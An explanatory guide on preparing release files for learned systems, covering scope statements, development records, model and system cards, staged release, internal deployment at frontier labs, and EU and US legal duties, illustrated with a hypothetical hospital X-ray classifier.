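# Documenting, testing and approving a learned system before it leaves the research lab

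## What a lab must show before a learned system is used

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include language models, image classifiers and much of the software that ranks job applications. Programmers write the training procedure but not the rules the finished system follows, so reading the code does not show what it will do. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) argues that ordinary software documentation fits these systems badly because the source code explains little, and the behaviour depends heavily on data and changes as the data changes.

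A lab that builds a learned system usually first has a good result on a benchmark or in a paper. Deployment means any use outside the experiment that produced the system, including use by the lab's own staff. Before deployment, the lab also needs a record of what the system is for and how it was developed, tests under the conditions of use, and a decision by someone with the authority to refuse. The documents covering these make up the release file.

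A hypothetical hospital lab has trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. Any image that scores above a set threshold moves to the front of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every image, so the classifier changes only the order. The lab trained and tested the classifier on several years of images from its own hospital. It performed well on the test, and a paper is forthcoming. The emergency department wants the classifier by winter.

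### Why a good score does not settle it

Researchers normally test a classifier on images that they set aside before training. Those images are new to the classifier, but they come from the same machines, the same kind of patient and the same labelling process as the training images. The test therefore measures how well the classifier works where its training images were collected.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. One measure was AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random image with a condition above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). By that measure, the models still performed well at the new sites. Averaged over the conditions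 each pair of sites shared, the better model's AUROC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi.

The cut-off tuned on NIH images did not work at Stanford. With it, that model flagged 42% of the NIH images that showed fluid in the lungs, but only 0.8% of such images at Stanford, or one out of 121. If every score at a new hospital drops by a similar amount, the order of the images stays the same, so the AUROC can hold up even though almost none of the images clears the old cut-off. Readers of a paper that gives only the AUROC would not see this failure, which matters for the invented hospital because its queue runs on the cut-off.

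The same study shows how a large total can mislead. Each model made 303,768 decisions, but the Stanford and Hanoi images together included only 34 collapsed lungs. A lab wouldn't learn much about that condition from those images.

A classifier can also score well for the wrong reason. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray, so many images labelled "collapsed lung" show patients already under treatment. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. An earlier test on NIH images found a wider gap, with 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without. The patients without a drain are the ones who most need a faster queue. The gap is hard to spot because the standard labels may not record drains. CheXpert, the public Stanford dataset, has no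 labels for them, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second classifier to find them.

Errors also matter more in use than in an experiment, because they can affect patients. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site. In a working queue, each false flag delays somebody else's scan, and a radiologist who has come to trust the order may read the scans at the back less closely. The inputs also differ between sites. Where the Stanford data recorded the view, 84% of images were front-to-back, the usual view for patients too ill to stand, compared with 38% at NIH.

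### The stages of release

A system can leave the lab in stages: research use, use by the lab's own staff, a limited trial, a public service, and finally downloadable weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. With each stage, the lab can see less of how the system is used and undo less of what it does, so it has to show more beforehand.

In research use, the system's outputs are used only in the experiment. The hospital lab can run its classifier on live images, as long as nobody who treats patients sees the result. A study protocol and permission to use the data are normally enough.

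Use of a system by the lab's own staff is often mistaken for further research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that current rules blur the line between exempt research and regulated deployment, so a system in daily use inside a company can escape every obligation. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, start using a model internally weeks or months before any release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Staff had an early version on 24 February 2026, and the public announcement came on 7 April.

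A model used inside the lab may have access to training infrastructure, security controls and private code, though few outsiders have examined it. Staff may also work with variants that lack the public product's safety filters. Some models are never released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos and that it does not plan to release. Delaney and colleagues therefore want a written argument for safety whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose what the model can do, what staff use it for, which safety measures surround it and who governs it. Internal use is even less reassuring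 in a hospital, where the lab's staff are clinicians who treat the public.

In a limited trial, the system is used by people outside the lab whom the lab has chosen and can contact directly. Before the trial starts, the lab should have results from another hospital or a later period, and a way for users to report problems. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) supports this stage because the developer can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption while it hosts the system for a few selected organisations. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, which it released in stages, starting with the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the time between releases allowed the company to analyse risks, and that findings from the smaller models informed its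 decisions about the larger ones.

A public service is open to people the lab doesn't know, some of whom will try to misuse it. The lab now needs to test the system against deliberate attacks and unexpected inputs. Once the service is running, the lab also needs to monitor it, and can still shut it down.

Once a model's weights are available for download, anyone who has them can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot shut it off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, start from the point that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw weights already released. The developer also can no longer see who uses the model, and a correction reaches only those users who choose to install it.

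Releasing a model's weights changes what the lab has to test. A developer can test a hosted model as it runs, filters included. For open weights, Tse and colleagues want the developer to measure what a well-resourced team could get the model to do by retraining it, because a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training and even well-meant retraining can weaken it. They also set a lower threshold for danger, so an ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be too risky in a downloadable one.

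They do not ask this much of every model. When an open model adds little to what people can already get easily, they consider the extra risk small, and they count outside scrutiny and local use on private data as benefits. Both points apply to the hospital lab, whose classifier would be little use to an attacker. But if the lab posts the weights and finds a chest-drain problem a year later, it won't have a list of the hospitals to warn.

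Labs can approach the last stage gradually. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, gave its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through a hosted service, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. But weights can leak during the hosted stage. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after its hosted release. A lab that plans to collect evidence during the hosted stage should therefore test the worst cases before that stage begins.

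### The documents

Six kinds of document turn up in release files. They grew up separately, and their names overlap in confusing ways.

The datasheet for a dataset is the oldest of the AI formats. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet states where the data came from and what it is fit for, and its prompts are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers.

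*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record of a single trained model. The proposal was a response to commercial products, including face recognition, whose systematic errors were discovered only after they had harmed people. The card states what the model is for, what it is not for, and how well it works for different groups of people. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that developers vary greatly in how fully they fill it in.

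A model rarely works alone. The classifier in the invented hospital also depends on the image feed, the threshold and the queue software, and a card for the classifier would leave most of that out. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed the system card to show how such parts interact, and Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) announced a first one, for the ranking of Instagram's feed. The term has since changed meaning, and readers now go to a system card to learn what the lab tested on a product and what protections it added before release. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) is a report of this kind, and so is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which goes into much greater technical depth.

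An evaluation report records which version of the system the testers ran, on what data, by what method, and with what result. It is the same kind of test record used in any branch of engineering, and no single paper introduced it. Cards summarise the report, but a reviewer who wants to check a number needs the report itself.

The safety case is older than any of these and comes from hazardous industries. Britain has required one for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform. A safety case is an argument that the evidence, taken together, shows a system is safe enough for a stated use, set out in steps that a critic can challenge one by one. It cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

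The risk report is the newest kind of document, and Anthropic introduced its version in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. The report covers the company's public models and the riskier internal ones. It assesses the overall danger they pose and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify continuing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the overall assessment, which system cards lack, but note that the company still largely reports on itself.

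### Who does what

The developer builds the system and writes most of the file. The tester runs the evaluations and preferably did not train the model. An independent reviewer, who has nothing to gain from a release, looks for weaknesses in the evidence and the argument. The approver decides whether the system can be released. The deploying organisation uses the system and observes the results. Its records matter too. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) quotes a respondent who wanted deployers to log what they deployed, what had changed since development and what went wrong.

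In a small lab one person may hold two of these roles, but the developer should not also be the approver, because the approver must be able to refuse. Large companies do not fully avoid this problem. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. The same two people decide on the deployment plans that follow, and the chief executive also runs the business.

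An outside reviewer can at least disagree in public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one part of Anthropic's February 2026 report and wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized the sample size and questions of a survey on how people used the model.

In the invented hospital the developer is a research engineer and the tester a statistician from the next corridor. A radiologist from another hospital reviews the file, the chief medical officer approves it, and the radiology department is the deploying organisation. Between them they have to decide:

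- Which patients and machines does the intended use cover? Children, bedside X-rays and patients who already have a drain each need an answer.
- How many collapsed lungs may the classifier miss, and how many false flags can the queue absorb in a shift? The lab has to fix both numbers before it sees the results.
- Where will the outside test images come from, who will label them, and will the labels record drains?
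- Should the classifier first run with its results hidden from the radiologists, and for how long?
- What must the notice to radiologists tell them about uses that the lab has not tested?
- How soon must a radiologist read an image that the classifier did not flag?
- Which failures will lead the department to switch the classifier off, and who may do it at three in the morning?
- If another hospital asks for the weights, does it get them?
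- Will the chief medical officer be free to refuse, with the emergency department waiting and winter close?

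## Defining the system and recording how it was made

The release file opens with a scope statement, which specifies what the lab wants approved, and a development record, which describes how the lab made it. Reviewers should read both before any test result, because a score means little until they know which system produced it and what data went into that system.

### The scope statement

The statement starts with the exact version. A name such as "the pneumothorax classifier" is not enough, since a lab may retrain a model several times under one name. The usual solution is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file and that changes whenever the file does. A reviewer can use it to check that the hospital has installed the same file that the testers ran. Otherwise, people can use an old model for months without knowing. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained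 language models* (2025) describes the case of AraBERT, an Arabic language model. In February 2020, its developers opened a page for it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and six days later another on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The weights and documentation on Hugging Face then stayed the same until July. Anyone who downloaded the model from there in between may have had outdated weights and could not have told from the page.

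The model is only one part of the system. For a language model, the component list also includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools the model can call, and the filters on its inputs and outputs. For the X-ray classifier, it includes the script that resizes the images, the threshold and the queue software. Changing one of these can matter as much as retraining, as the cut-off that failed at Stanford showed. A reviewer uses the list to check that the testers ran the whole system, and later to decide whether a change needs new approval.

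A reviewer learns from the entries on users and setting who will act on an output and what they will do next. Showing a flag to a radiologist who is opening an image is a different use from sending the same flag to a junior doctor's phone at night. If the statement doesn't specify the users and setting, a system built for the first use can end up in the second without anyone having tested it for that.

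Descriptions of inputs tend to be vague. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) checked 132 model documents against 22 questions. More than half described the inputs, but most of these descriptions were too general to use. One document described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", without making clear whether it works on news, reviews or transcribed speech. The paper contrasts this with Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in camera images. The card gives the image size and the conditions in which the model may fail, such as dark scenes and objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. A tester can turn each of these details into a test, and a buyer can check a camera against them.

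Only 32% of the documents listed any uses to avoid. The uses worth listing are those that somebody is likely to try, and the terms that describe them need definitions. "Adult", for example, could mean over 16 or over 18. Even a Google DeepMind safety case contained undefined terms.

For the invented hospital, the scope statement could look like this:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| System | Pneumothorax queue, release 1.3: model weights (fingerprint 7c41e9), image-preparation script 12, threshold 0.62, queue software 4.1. |
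| Task | The system scores each image for signs of a collapsed lung and moves images that score 0.62 or more to the front of the reading queue, in order of arrival. |
| Users | Radiologists who read the emergency queue at this hospital. No other staff see the score or the flag. |
| Inputs | Frontal chest X-rays, standing or bedside, of patients aged 18 or over, from the five machines listed in the annex. The software leaves any other image unscored and in its usual place. |
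| Setting | The emergency department, day and night. A radiologist reads every image, flagged or not. |
| Excluded uses | Diagnosing or ruling out a collapsed lung. Deciding on treatment or discharge. Leaving an image unread. Children. Any other hospital. Following up patients who already have a chest drain (the software cannot recognise drains and will still score these images). |
| Changes | Any change to the weights, script, threshold, software or list of machines makes a new release, which needs its own approval. |

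The system includes bedside images because patients too ill to stand may need the fast queue most, so the lab has to test those images separately. The exclusion for drains is harder to enforce. Software can read the patient's age and the machine from the data attached to an image, but in this hospital that data doesn't record drains. The lab decided to accept the extra flags rather than build a drain detector, and it now has to find out how many there are.

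### The development record

For each source of data, the lab records where and when the data were collected, on which machines, and under what permission it holds them. A reviewer can then compare the patients in the training data with those in the scope statement, and check that a permission granted for research also covers clinical use. A lab that skips this may have to withdraw the model after release. Labs that use public datasets often can't find this information. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) examined 321 dataset cards on Hugging Face and found the source of the data in 18% of them and the licence in 41%.

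Only 12% of those cards had information on the annotators, the people who labelled the data. The hospital's labels could come from radiologists who reread the old images, or from a program that searched the old reports for "pneumothorax". Such a program might count "no pneumothorax" as a case. If the record gives the method, a reviewer can ask a radiologist to reread 200 images and count the disagreements with the labels. Newer labelling methods need to be recorded too. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) discusses a monitoring scheme in which a language model extracts labels from radiology reports, and points out that those labels may be wrong.

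Labs also leave images out, often for good reasons such as blurring or an uncertain label. But these images are hard to classify, and the emergency department will keep producing them, so a score reported without them comes from an easier test than the classifier's actual work. If the record counts the exclusions by reason, a reviewer can ask for a second test with the images put back.

Overlap between training and test data can also inflate a test score. A very ill patient may have ten X-rays in a week. If six go into the training set and four into the test set, the classifier can do well on those four by recognizing the patient's ribs or pacemaker. The lab should split the data by patient and record how it did so. A reviewer can check the split in minutes by comparing the two lists of patient numbers. The check is much harder for language models, because training text collected from the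 web may include the test questions, sometimes reworded.

The list of training runs should include the failures and give each run's settings, data version and result. If the lab trained 40 models and kept the one with the best test score, some of that model's lead is luck and will vanish on new images. A reviewer who sees only the winning run cannot allow for that. The list also helps a new engineer rebuild the model after the original engineer has left.

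Engineers learn a lot about where a model fails while building it, but little of that gets into the paper. In the X-ray lab, they might know that the classifier relies on drains and sometimes mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a lung. The entry on known failures gives an example of each, with what the lab tried and whether it worked. Testers can start with these examples. If nobody records the failures, radiologists may have to discover them for themselves.

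The security entry records where the starting model came from, who could alter the data or the weights, and where the copies are. Many labs build on a model from a public site, and *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) cites earlier research on malicious files on such sites. A reviewer needs the entry to rule out tampering, and can compare the download with the publisher's fingerprint and look through the access log.

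Published model cards rarely cover security. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared 26 guidelines on AI ethics with ten real model cards. Sixteen of the guidelines called for developers to explain their protection against outside threats, but none of the ten cards included such an explanation. Some developers may have left it out to avoid revealing their defences publicly, but that reason doesn't apply to an internal release file.

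### How complete real records are

Most of the evidence comes from public model cards on Hugging Face, so it reveals little about the private files of hospitals or companies. The best-known study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), used data from October 2022. Of the 74,970 models then on the site, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Using keyword searches, the researchers found a filled-in training section in 74% of the cards, a limitations section in 17% and an evaluation section in 15%.

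They also sorted the filled-in limitations sections by topic. About 30% dealt with limits of the data, such as unfiltered text from the internet, and 27% with limits of the model, such as a maximum input length. About 12% contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was "not intended for production". At least 31% covered none of these topics. Developers of the 100 most downloaded models seem more willing to warn users against relying on a model than to explain what goes wrong. Their limitations sections included a disclaimer in 89% of cases, but only a little over half described a limit of the data or of the model.

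In a sample of 378 model cards from July 2022, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that 52% had a section on intended use, but in 31% of the whole sample this section contained only a heading.

More models have cards now. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) counted 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face in December 2025, of which 753,881, or 33%, had no documentation file. Its list of the most common words in the existing files begins with "information", "needed", "model" and "optional". These words probably come from unfilled fields in Hugging Face's template, which has "More Information Needed" in every field the author is supposed to complete.

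Erfan and colleagues found the same problem in AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what a model consists of and where it came from. They used a program to generate one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. All the required fields were complete. The description field was filled in for 99.99% of the bills, but only 0.22% had a meaningful description. Limitations appeared in 17%, the same share as in the 2022 data, though the methods differ too much for a firm comparison. The program probably caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any model, although many model cards have one, and the researchers warn that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear. Those rules may also have affected the figure for descriptions.

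*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated each topic in 100 cards from a range of model types as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, metrics and computing needs. Around 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially, and roughly 60% addressed out-of-scope uses. The cards were not a random sample of the site, so these higher rates don't show that the typical card has improved. The study also counted 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage alone, so anyone comparing models may have to look for the same fact under different headings.

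Frontier companies write far more, but they emphasise different things. In late 2025, according to Mamirov and colleagues, OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on the system as a whole, including its risks as an agent, and Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the environmental footprint and fine-tuning. The researchers then had three language models score the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80% of the maximum, and most other providers stayed below 60%. Providers lost the most points for missing information on deception, hallucination and child safety. A high score means that a company has published specific information on most topics, but the tests behind that information could still be poor.

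A shared template would at least make the documents comparable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting one, and Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes a session where companies discussed it. Under the plan, every sector would use the same basic fields, and each could add a "profile" explaining how those fields apply to its work. A radiology profile could, for example, require the inputs entry to name the machine and the view.

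Lack of time does not fully explain the gaps. For the study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. It is less clear whether better documentation attracts users. Downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models but didn't measurably change for the other 26, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that popular models had longer cards in a sample of 66,909, but popular models may also attract more careful authors.

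### Keeping the records accurate

A record that is correct when the lab writes it can be wrong three months later. Suppose the hospital's engineer finishes the file in spring. Over the summer she adds 4,000 images, retrains the model, and lowers the threshold to 0.55 because the new scores run lower. Each change is sensible, but the file still lists the threshold as 0.62, and the known failures it lists are those of the old model, which nobody uses any more.

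Documents that people write by hand after development become outdated as the data, code and settings keep changing. Nirujan and colleagues, who reviewed 44 studies, call this code–document drift. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) compared successive major versions of models and found that the model card had changed in 71% of cases. In the rest, the new version apparently came with the old card. Mamirov and colleagues observe the same problem at frontier companies, where major updates rarely lead to new documentation.

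The remedy is to have scripts generate as much of the record as possible. The training script logs its settings, the data version and the fingerprints of the finished files, and the test script logs its results. When the lab builds a release, another script copies these values into the release file. It stops the build if a fingerprint doesn't match or a required result is missing. Nirujan and colleagues describe several systems that work roughly like this. People still have to write the intended use, the exclusions and the known failures, but the script can send those entries back to them whenever the model changes.

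Better tools help with consistency more than with accuracy. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks where data scientists write code. It displays the model card next to the code, links sections of the card to the code they describe, and lists empty sections before export. In a trial, 16 people worked on a card with three planted errors that contradicted the code, eight of them using DocML. Six of the eight with DocML kept the card consistent with the notes in the notebook, while six of the eight without it did not. But the DocML group corrected only nine of its 24 planted errors, and the other group corrected ten.

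A language model can also draft the card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, generated cards for 48 models from each model's paper and technical files. Twenty-six of the drafts were entirely correct, and most of the others had only a few errors, such as guesses or citations that didn't support the text. They chose popular models with long, careful cards, so a lab with thin records would probably get worse drafts. The drafts also relied mainly on the research paper and hardly at all on the configuration files. That is a weakness for a release file, because the paper may describe an earlier version than the one the lab wants to install.

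Even a record generated directly from logs contains only what the lab chose to log. Nirujan and colleagues cite a study of 85 open-source projects that used software for checking fairness, privacy or explanations. The projects' developers routinely logged training metrics and system performance, but rarely results for subgroups. A card generated from such logs would be accurate but would not show whether the model does worse for women or for older patients.

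The classifier could be unsafe even if the hospital's release script worked perfectly. The file could have every field filled in, matching fingerprints and an AUROC taken directly from the test log, even though most of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain beside them. The script can check that the file includes a result for patients without drains, but a person has to notice if that result is based on too few patients, such as nine.

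## Finding out which laws and outside commitments apply

A lab may have to give parts of its release file to a regulator, a customer or the public. The requirements depend on where the system goes, what it does, whether it is still in research and, for the largest models, how much computing went into training. Working this out early lets the lab collect evidence as it goes, which is much easier than reconstructing signed test logs two years later. Several deadlines changed during 2026, so a checklist from 2025 is probably wrong.

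### Where the research exemption ends

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of these laws, but it has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a lab develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

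"Putting into service" includes a lab's own use of a system for its intended purpose. If a company's recruiters start ranking applicants with a tool from its research lab, the exemption ends, even if nobody outside the company has seen the tool. Under recital 25, a system built for a purpose other than research remains subject to the Act when a scientist uses it in a study.

The limits of the research exemption are unclear in places. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* (2026), a summary of a paper by Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, finds the terms "real-world testing" and "sole purpose" ambiguous enough to create loopholes, and warns that a strict reading could hold back legitimate research. The hospital lab faces this ambiguity when it runs its classifier on live images and hides the results. No patient is affected, but the images and the setting are real. The lab should write down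 why it considers this research and the date on which a radiologist will first see a flag, because its reasons no longer hold from that date.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The Act's heaviest documentation duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

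The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A system lawfully in use before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

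Article 11 requires the provider, usually the developer, to complete the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Much of the list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* matches a good scope statement and development record: intended purpose, versions, origin of the data, labelling method and security measures. Other entries are easy to overlook. The provider must explain why its performance metrics suit the system, so the hospital lab would have to justify reporting an AUROC when its queue runs on a cut-off. The responsible people must date and sign the test reports. The file must also include an assessment of the human-oversight measures, a description of any changes planned in advance, and a plan for monitoring the system after release.

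For many products, a notified body, which is an inspection organisation approved by a national authority, reviews the documentation before sale. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it also gets full access to the training and test data where it needs to. Makers of medical devices go through one assessment that covers both the device law and the AI Act. Small and medium-sized firms may use a shorter documentation form, which the Commission must supply and notified bodies must accept.

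A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk, even though Annex III lists the system's use, must document that conclusion before release and show it to the authorities on request.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe's note *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the amendments did not postpone these duties. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

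The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A lab that fine-tunes another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Providers that don't sign it must show compliance another way. Signatories complete a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's design, training process, data, computing and energy use. The form marks which entries go to companies that build on the model and which go only to authorities that ask for them. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to complete the form unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale.

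The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Code, it must also send the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains how the provider assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. If the provider is acting in good faith and sends an interim report, the full one may follow up to 15 business days later.

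### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. When such a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how much outside evaluators took part. These larger developers must also publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for breaking the commitments in it, including those that were previously voluntary.

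Staff use doesn't count as release under SB 53. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless they give the office another reasonable schedule. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to announcement in six weeks, so a model can be put into internal use and announced between two summaries.

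New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's law and applies from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Congress could still override both laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily block certain state AI laws, so a lab should check the law again before each release.

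### Federal review in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before companies market them. Most applicants use the 510(k) route, showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what an application for an AI device should cover, including data management, model development, validation, cybersecurity and monitoring. An appendix has a sample model card. The recommendations are not binding. An AI device can qualify as equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

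Frontier models have no comparable federal review, only a voluntary one. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, which can be well before the public release. The order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement.

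Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already signed testing agreements with the government in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the new order creates a lasting process for review before release, even though taking part is voluntary.

Officials finished the framework for this testing by the August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. A lab without an invitation therefore cannot plan for the tests. The accord that several companies signed with the White House in September is a separate set of voluntary commitments.

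### The duties side by side

| Law or commitment | Trigger | Document | Deadline | Reader | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A use in Annex III, or a product under Annex I that needs outside assessment | Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Before release; duties start 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Authorities; a notified body where the procedure includes one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower for smaller firms) |
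| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing the model on the EU market; guideline threshold of 10²³ operations | Model Documentation Form, for signatories of the Code | Ready at release; in force | AI Office and national authorities on request; companies building on the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Safety and Security Model Report, for signatories of the Code | By market release, with a possible short delay; in force | AI Office | Same as for other general-purpose models |
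| California SB 53, release | New or substantially modified model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report | At or before release; in force | The public | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| California SB 53, internal use | Model above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Every three months, or another agreed schedule; in force | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
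| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's thresholds for large developers | Safety framework, release and incident reports | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FDA premarket review | Marketing a medical device that needs review | 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval application | Before marketing; 90 days before for a 510(k) | FDA reviewers | Seizure, court orders and fines |
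| Executive Order 14409 | A developer volunteers a covered frontier model | Access to the model; the details are unpublished | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Federal agencies | None |

### One document for two laws

OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both California and the EU. It is the safety framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said that the company's older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond the law in places.

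OpenAI mostly combined the EU's and California's requirements. Its list of risks includes harmful manipulation because of the EU Code; California's definition of catastrophic risk has no counterpart. Its description of loss of control uses California's wording to include conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. One report on each model serves as both the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in Europe, and an American subsidiary is responsible in California.

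OpenAI also follows a combined timetable. It reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes material changes within 30 days. Every six months it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the Code's test.

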